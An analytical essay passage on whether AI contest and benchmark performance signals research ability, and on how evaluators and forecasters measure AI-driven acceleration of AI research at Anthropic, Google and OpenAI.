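The strongest evidence that contest results can foreshadow research results comes from mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal and up from Google's score of 28 the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

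In May 2026, ten months after the olympiad, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Before then, there were good reasons to doubt that olympiad performance had much to do with research, since every olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in an hour or two.

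More results followed within months. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, came in November.

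This doesn't establish that contest training led to the discoveries. The models improved in many ways in between, and developers worked on research mathematics directly. But olympiad gold in 2025 did turn out to be an early sign of research ability, even though olympiad problems are artificial. Success in programming contests could likewise be an early sign of ability in AI research, if AI research has the features that made rapid progress in mathematics possible.

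Most importantly, a computer can check a proof. In a language such as Lean, mathematicians write a proof in small steps, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A model can then make thousands of wrong attempts with little harm, because the checker rejects them.

Counterexamples can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture states that if a function is built from polynomials and a certain quantity calculated from its derivatives is a non-zero constant, then another polynomial function can reverse it. A function that meets these conditions but gives the same output for two different inputs would refute the conjecture, because it can't be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample found with Fable is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been highly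 unlikely to find it.

Attempts to solve a mathematics problem also require only thinking and calculation, so nobody has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a training run. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years.

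Finally, mathematicians had already chosen the questions. The Navier–Stokes problem has a precise statement and a million-dollar prize, so the agents didn't have to decide whether it was worth solving.

### Which parts of AI research are like mathematics

| Kind of work | Goal fixed in advance? | How people find out whether it succeeded | Cost of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated conjecture | Yes | A proof checker | Low |
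| Making code faster | Yes | Tests and a clock | Usually low |
| Reproducing a result | Yes | Comparison with the paper | Low to very high |
| Running and debugging experiments | Usually | Tests, scores and a researcher's judgement | Low to very high |
| Interpreting results | No | Further experiments and other researchers | Often high |
| Choosing questions | No | What the research leads to | High, often after years |

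Making code faster has all the features that helped in mathematics, so AlphaEvolve's results are the kind one would expect. Finding a better training method is harder. It has a clear score, but the most informative test is a large training run, and no laboratory can afford thousands of those. The emergent misalignment project was even less like mathematics because it had no stated result for a model to prove.

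Reports on what AI agents do inside companies fit this pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting existing software, finding security flaws and optimising code. The agents were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgement.

But ease of checking may be only part of the explanation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested such explanations by having GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on various properties. Its author concluded that it was hard to describe AI's greatest strengths in terms of simple, measurable properties of tasks.

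This is only weak evidence against Greenblatt. A program scores every task in METR's suite, so the study compared tasks that are easy to check with ones that are slightly less easy to check. The data could miss even a large difference between contest problems and open-ended research.

### METR's tests of judgement

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, published alongside METR's new time horizons, also covered tasks without an automatic score. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff judged the designs. Press accounts of the results differ. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but it also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, METR's verdict was "clearly below the bar". The summary of Faisal's article says that no model cleared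 the bar, which doesn't match METR's wording.

The first two statements could both be true if the bar is a minimum standard, because a design could pass it and still not be one that METR would choose to run. On that reading, models improved noticeably in a year but weren't yet doing useful work of this kind.

That trend is hard to extrapolate because the difference between the two verdicts has no numerical value and METR had only a few judgement tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

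In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe how they made a dataset of such arguments, which METR (2026) had already used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It is meant to test reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one. The dataset contains 951 objections to short arguments, with ratings by human experts, because people who disagree about the answer to such a question can often still agree on whether an objection is good.

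One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated this objection at or near 0 out of 1, because the first premise only describes what someone believes. The moral claim is implicit in the second premise, which implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do. Claude Opus 4 rated the objection 0.9 and called it "excellent".

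Cooper and colleagues score a model by checking whether it ranks each pair of objections to the same argument in the same order as the human rater. A wrong order adds an error equal to the difference between the two human ratings, and a right order adds none. Suppose the rater gives three objections 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that swaps only the last two has an average error of 0.1/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps only the first two, the average error is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, because it has confused an excellent objection with a mediocre one.

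In 2025, GPT-5 had the lowest average error, 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better. But when the researchers compared versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning, it made little difference:

| Model | Error without extended reasoning | Error with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
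| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.02, so none of these differences means much. Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess for why it didn't is that companies train it mainly on mathematics and programming, and that what models learn there doesn't carry over to philosophical questions. OpenAI's o4-mini has a high Codeforces rating, but its error of 0.104 was no better than the 0.103 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without extended reasoning.

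The dataset has weaknesses. One person, Emery Cooper, supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the model comparisons use Cooper's ratings as the standard. Objections written by AI are mostly weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the writing style. Skill at judging philosophical arguments may also not transfer to judging experiments.

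### Can research taste be measured?

Research taste matters most when experiments are expensive. Suppose one researcher picks experiments that succeed 20% of the time, and another picks ones that succeed 5% of the time. On average, the first needs five experiments for each success and the second needs 20. The difference is $15 per success if each experiment costs a dollar, and $1.5 million if each costs $100,000. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could afford to test many bad ideas, but a laboratory that tests ideas in large training runs can't.

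METR has looked for signs of taste by watching how models handle open-ended work. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. But in a separate research task, METR saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). METR later added a task called Sunlight, in which the agent investigates an open-ended question and writes a report, and used it with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). Sunlight tests more of the research process than a scored task does, but people have to judge the results, and they can disagree or prefer a report that merely reads well.

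Early impressions of an idea can be misleading too. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas written by either an expert or a language model, spending over 100 hours on each. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after they were carried out. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas, so a test based only on expert ratings of proposals would have overestimated the AI's taste.

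A cheaper method is to ask a model which of two ideas will work better, when the answer is known but the model hasn't seen it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) did this with pairs of ideas from published papers and their benchmark results. OpenAI's o3, which is much better at contest programming than most people, did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on such comparisons and able to look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of questions about natural language processing, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for human experts.

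These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks will eventually give models good taste. People who expect it to can cite mathematics, where models must have learned something about which approaches are promising, since brute force would not have found the Jacobian counterexample. They can also cite METR's evaluation-design task, on which models improved in a year when much of their training was on verifiable tasks. But developers also changed other parts of the training that year, so it is unclear which part caused the improvement.

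Sceptics can cite two results from 2025 models. Extended reasoning didn't help with philosophical arguments, and o3 failed to predict which ideas would work. More recently, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. This is evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show whether the gap will close.

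The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that laboratories could also train research taste directly, by rewarding models for correctly predicting how experiments turn out. They could use records from the huge numbers of experiments they run. The method would work best for choosing between known options when experiments quickly produce a numerical result. It would help less with surprises such as emergent misalignment.

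## How much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

When people at an AI company say that AI is accelerating their research, they may mean that AI writes most of the code, that each researcher gets more done, or that the company's models are improving faster. Only the last is a change in the pace of progress, and that pace can stay the same even as AI writes much more of the code and researchers get much more done. Outsiders can observe very little of this, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released some internal data or let an outside evaluator see it.

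### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) worked out what this could mean for research, though some colleagues disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code grows and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. Eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

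Research also needs computing power to run experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stayed the same, 2.8 times the labour would multiply the pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

AI may also use more lines of code than a person would for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure.

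| | Counting every line | If AI's code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of progress, with the same compute | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Kwa found that the 2.8 figure barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. But Demirer and colleagues estimated a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, for ordinary software projects. With that value, under Kwa's formulas, an eightfold rise in code would require Anthropic's staff to write code about 270 times as fast per hour as before, which is hard to believe. Either extra code is more useful in an AI laboratory than in an ordinary project, or much of Anthropic's new code has little value. Kwa has seen such low-value code at METR, where people now redo a project's whole statistical method just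 for one sanity check.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. The researchers' own median estimate in March 2026 was four times. A fourfold gain would have more than doubled the pace of progress by Greenblatt's formula, but Anthropic stated in April that the speedup was "well short" of a doubling. Staff surveys are probably the weakest evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

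### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how fast the models themselves improved, rather than inferring the pace of progress from code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

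The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff involved, so it may not have been unanimous.

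The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

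Including Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after it. A one-off jump would be weak evidence about next year, but the unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

Lewis's objection, that the spacing between models depends on the choice of formula, applies here too. If the index stretches the distances between the strongest models, it will show an acceleration that another index might not.

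The index also can't show what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its original index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR found an increase of almost exactly the same size at Anthropic, but the earlier increase happened well before agents could do much research. A new training method can evidently speed up progress as much as automation is supposed to have.

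METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the benchmarks mostly contain such tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding without that limit, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. But the index would look much the same if Anthropic's models had doubled their rate of improvement at checkable work and made no extra progress in research taste.

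### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR had to consider other changes at Anthropic that could produce better models, such as more chips and more researchers. Anthropic had been adding chips throughout the earlier period too, so compute could explain the faster pace only if its growth had also sped up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The same reasoning applies to headcount, which METR also examined.

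METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, so if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's extra help, the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa's calculation gives a similar figure, although it uses a different starting period.

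Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than 50% of that acceleration to AI. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, their company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing them, as distinct from chips for training the final model. Suppose that research labour and experimental compute both double. By Greenblatt's formula the pace of research also doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. AI then accounts for only about half of the acceleration, and for less if some of the additional labour came from new staff.

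Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the whole acceleration began with AI. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting what would happen if the chips ran out, because the same AI would then produce a much smaller acceleration.

Events at OpenAI suggest that researchers there could use more chips than they have. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to them in one set of training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. According to OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost.

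Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, though METR could disclose that it had done so. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said this was to protect information that could help other developers. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

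Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions are a reason to treat the 80% as an informed opinion. METR's staff saw far more than anyone else outside the company, and Mowshowitz reports that they hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration.

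Such redactions can hide how close a company may be to a safety threshold, as two versions of an Anthropic report show. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that it had passed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

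METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

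### No measured acceleration at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name published in October, found the opposite, with "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

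AI wrote most of the code at both companies, but Google reported no measurable change in its pace of progress while the other company reported a doubling. The share of AI-written code alone was therefore not enough to predict how much the pace would change.

The two companies may simply differ, but they also use different indices, and separating AI's contribution from everybody else's is partly a matter of judgement. Google attributed an above-trend model to compute, whereas METR ruled out compute as the explanation for an above-trend series of models. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, would be consistent with rapid acceleration at Anthropic and little at some of its competitors.

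Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* interview in which he said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the better quality and faster release of the Gemini 4 models. AI now helps the company's researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

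The interview and the report are compatible if AI has taken over work that people used to do, or has offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In either case, AI could be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before. Progress may also have sped up in six weeks, but the interview is poor evidence of that. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Epoch AI includes a version of its analysis that fills in the dates between releases because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

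### How agents do on the laboratories' own tasks

OpenAI has published the most detail about what researchers do with AI. By mid-August 2026, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour people worked. As recently as May, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

Each researcher also ran more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. One team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of researchers' effort.

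OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The subtitle means that agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to check on a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Without human help, they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours.

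Agents can therefore do nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, at a company whose models have a time horizon of about a work week by METR's method. Naam combined OpenAI's data with similar figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and compared horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the horizon on METR's scale was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. In another comparison, Naam puts the best model available on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

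### Why the internal horizons are so short

The ratios of 133 and 177 are less informative than those of 33 and 41, because OpenAI and Google may not have been using the best model on 1 September. All of the ratios use METR horizons that Naam estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured horizons, so an error in that conversion would change every ratio.

Measuring the horizon at 80% success also widens the gap. If the 12-minute horizon counts only unaided successes, as the 46% figure does, one can draw METR's curve through both figures, taking 2 hours 50 minutes as the middle of the two-to-four-hour range. The curve gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes. A 40-hour week is about 18 times as long. That gap is still large, but measured in doublings it is little more than half the gap at 80%.

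One reason for the difference is that some real requests are impossible, whereas METR removes impossible tasks from its suite when it finds them. A researcher may ask for a result that the data can't provide, or forget to mention a file that the agent has no permission to open. Such requests lower horizons most at high success rates. If one request in ten were impossible whatever its length, agents would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Fitting the curve to the possible requests alone would then raise the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to about 13. One in ten is only an illustration, but Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

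The two horizons may also be based on different people's working times. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task. If those estimates were for OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code, this difference alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. Together with a modest number of impossible requests, it could explain the entire gap. Nobody has published the data needed to check this, and METR's factor of 5 to 18 comes from a few tasks at one organisation.

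Other differences are harder to quantify. METR's tasks have complete instructions and an automatic test, while a researcher may type one vague sentence and expect to clarify it later. OpenAI used a classifier to judge from each session's record whether the agent had succeeded, and left out the sessions where the outcome was unclear. Those sessions could have involved unusually easy or unusually hard tasks, so leaving them out could bias the results in either direction.

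None of this justifies reading METR's horizon as the length of job that a company can hand to an agent without supervision. Naam's comparison is persuasive on that point. A manager at OpenAI cares how well agents handle OpenAI's vague requests compared with staff who know the code, and the internal figures are much closer to measuring that than METR's are.

Naam's claim about the trend is weaker. Naam concludes that AI is improving far more slowly than forecasters think, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But researchers change what they ask for as agents improve. OpenAI wrote in its September post that researchers were already delegating higher-level and longer tasks. For example, if 80% of requests were checks on training runs, with 79% success, and 20% were complex inference code, with 25% success, the overall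 success rate would be 68%. An even split would lower this to 52%, although the agents would be no worse at either kind of work. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. To measure the trend properly, OpenAI would have to give successive models the same sample of old requests.

Naam leaves Anthropic out because it hasn't published comparable data, so the internal horizons don't directly test METR's finding that the pace of research at Anthropic has doubled. A short horizon at Anthropic wouldn't refute that finding either. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. A measure of unaided work would count those tasks as failures, but a researcher who spends ten minutes correcting an agent and gets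 six hours of work back still saves most of a day.

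## How forecasters use these measures to date automated AI research

Within a week of METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. A panel of experts asked a broader question that spring had given a median date of 2050. The different definitions explain part of this gap. Forecasters also extrapolate from different measures and disagree about how much the hardest parts of research will hold back the rest.

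### The measures that forecasters extend

The simplest method is to extend a trend until it reaches a level that would matter. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) does this with METR's time horizons, assuming they double every 170 days, to estimate when a model would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, or 400 times as long, so reaching it would take 8.6 doublings, or about four years. The author thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at around that point.

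The choice of a month was a guess. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) lists this among the "huge weaknesses" of time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would. The group therefore added two measures. One is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group trusts most, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

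An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and thought the excess over 1 doubled every five months. He guessed that an uplift of 20 would correspond to an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028.

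The answer depends heavily on today's uplift. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers and changes only that one.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Smaller time saving in METR's follow-up trial | April 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because the developers who gained most from AI tended to avoid METR's trial. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their own gains. The dates in the table differ by more than two and a half years because of a number that nobody has measured well.

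Contest ratings don't fit this method. AI has already passed the best human contestants, yet AI companies still need their engineers, so the top human rating can't be the threshold for automating coding. Nobody has proposed a higher threshold, and ratings above the human range only compare AI systems with each other.

One exception is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute asked its panel to forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the contest benchmark that olympiad medallists helped build, and called such results a useful indicator of AI's potential to improve AI. The percentage of problems solved can at least keep rising after a model beats the best human, until the model solves them all.

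### How the AI Futures Project's model works

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will continue at the same rate. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project tries to represent those causes separately. Progress in the model depends on computing power, human labour and AI's help with research. It slows if the supply of chips grows more slowly and speeds up if AI takes over more of the research.

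The first of the model's three stages ends with the automated coder. In the original version, the forecasters estimated when the automated coder would arrive by choosing a time horizon that would be enough and estimating the compute needed to reach it.

The second stage is about research taste. An automated coder lets a company run experiments faster, but the company still has to choose good ones and learn from them. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all the research without people. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments holds the company back.

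In the third stage, AI improves AI. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but the easiest ideas run out. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before and makes AI twice as productive at research. The time per doubling then falls by a quarter each time, from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. This is an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much effort instead, the feedback would fade, and the time per doubling would rise from 12 months to 15 and then to almost 19.

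The AI Futures Project bases some of the model's numbers on data and describes the rest as "intuitive guesses". Anyone can change the numbers on the group's website.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's report. They calculated from METR's estimates that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

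All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development. Before the report, the earliest of their median dates was around the end of 2028. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. They compared several methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
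|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

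The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most rely on Anthropic's internal data, METR's reading of that data, or what Anthropic's staff think of their own productivity. If Anthropic's recent acceleration has some cause other than AI, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

Another weakness of the February date is that Lifland and colleagues got it by leaving the model unchanged and discarding every run that didn't match METR's estimate. That is sensible if the model is broadly right, but a model that gives less than a 4% chance to something that then happens may itself be wrong, and the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach strong conclusions. When they also required runs to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

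Reinforcement learning may also have caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist comments on METR's report and splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this reading, each company got one boost from the same training method, but Anthropic got it later.

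This is a serious alternative, though the public data are sparse and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because a new training method gives a lasting but limited boost, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. If Anthropic's pace rises well above double in 2027, that will be hard to explain as one late boost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also complains that people treat METR's results as news, when AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

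### What happens when half the work gets faster

Speeding up part of a job helps less than one might expect. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies a rule from computing called Amdahl's law to AI research. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. As an illustration, suppose that AI makes half of research work ten times faster. A project that took 100 days now takes 50 days for the unchanged half and 5 for the other, or 55 in total, so it is 1.8 times as fast. If AI did the first half a hundred times faster, the project would take 50.5 days. However fast that half becomes, the project can never be more than twice as fast while the other half is unchanged.

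| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole project if that share is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times as fast | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times as fast | 20 times |

The formula also works in reverse. If AI has really made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, it must have sped up at least 41% of the work, because eliminating the time spent on any smaller share would produce less than a 1.7-fold speedup.

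People do more of a task when it becomes faster, but Amdahl's law assumes that their mixture of work stays the same. A laboratory with poor judgement but very fast coding could test many more ideas and rely less on choosing well. However, it would need chips to run those tests, and automated coding does not supply them.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the shortage of chips may still matter. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he distinguishes two conclusions that people often conflate. He thinks the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research is now much stronger, but the evidence that progress will then keep accelerating is only moderately stronger.

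Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strong view, held by some economists, that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. The argument is that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled through more labour while the growth of compute did not speed up. A shortage of chips could still slow progress later, and some better methods may work only in training runs larger than today's. Even if progress never became self-reinforcing, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

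Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, again argues that extra compute for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's faster pace. If it did, the company hasn't shown how much of a speedup labour alone can produce.

Tadepalli also objects to the last step in the AI Futures Project's forecast, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts at everything. People who expect a long wait for such AI often accept that AI may soon do AI research, but think progress in other fields will require data that only experience in those fields can provide. METR's report is about automating AI research, so it contains nothing that should change their minds.

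Davidson revised the essay six days after publishing it, making the shorter dates conditional on taking METR's report at face value and allowing that the speedup may come more from coding than from research skill.

### If agents are weak at open-ended research

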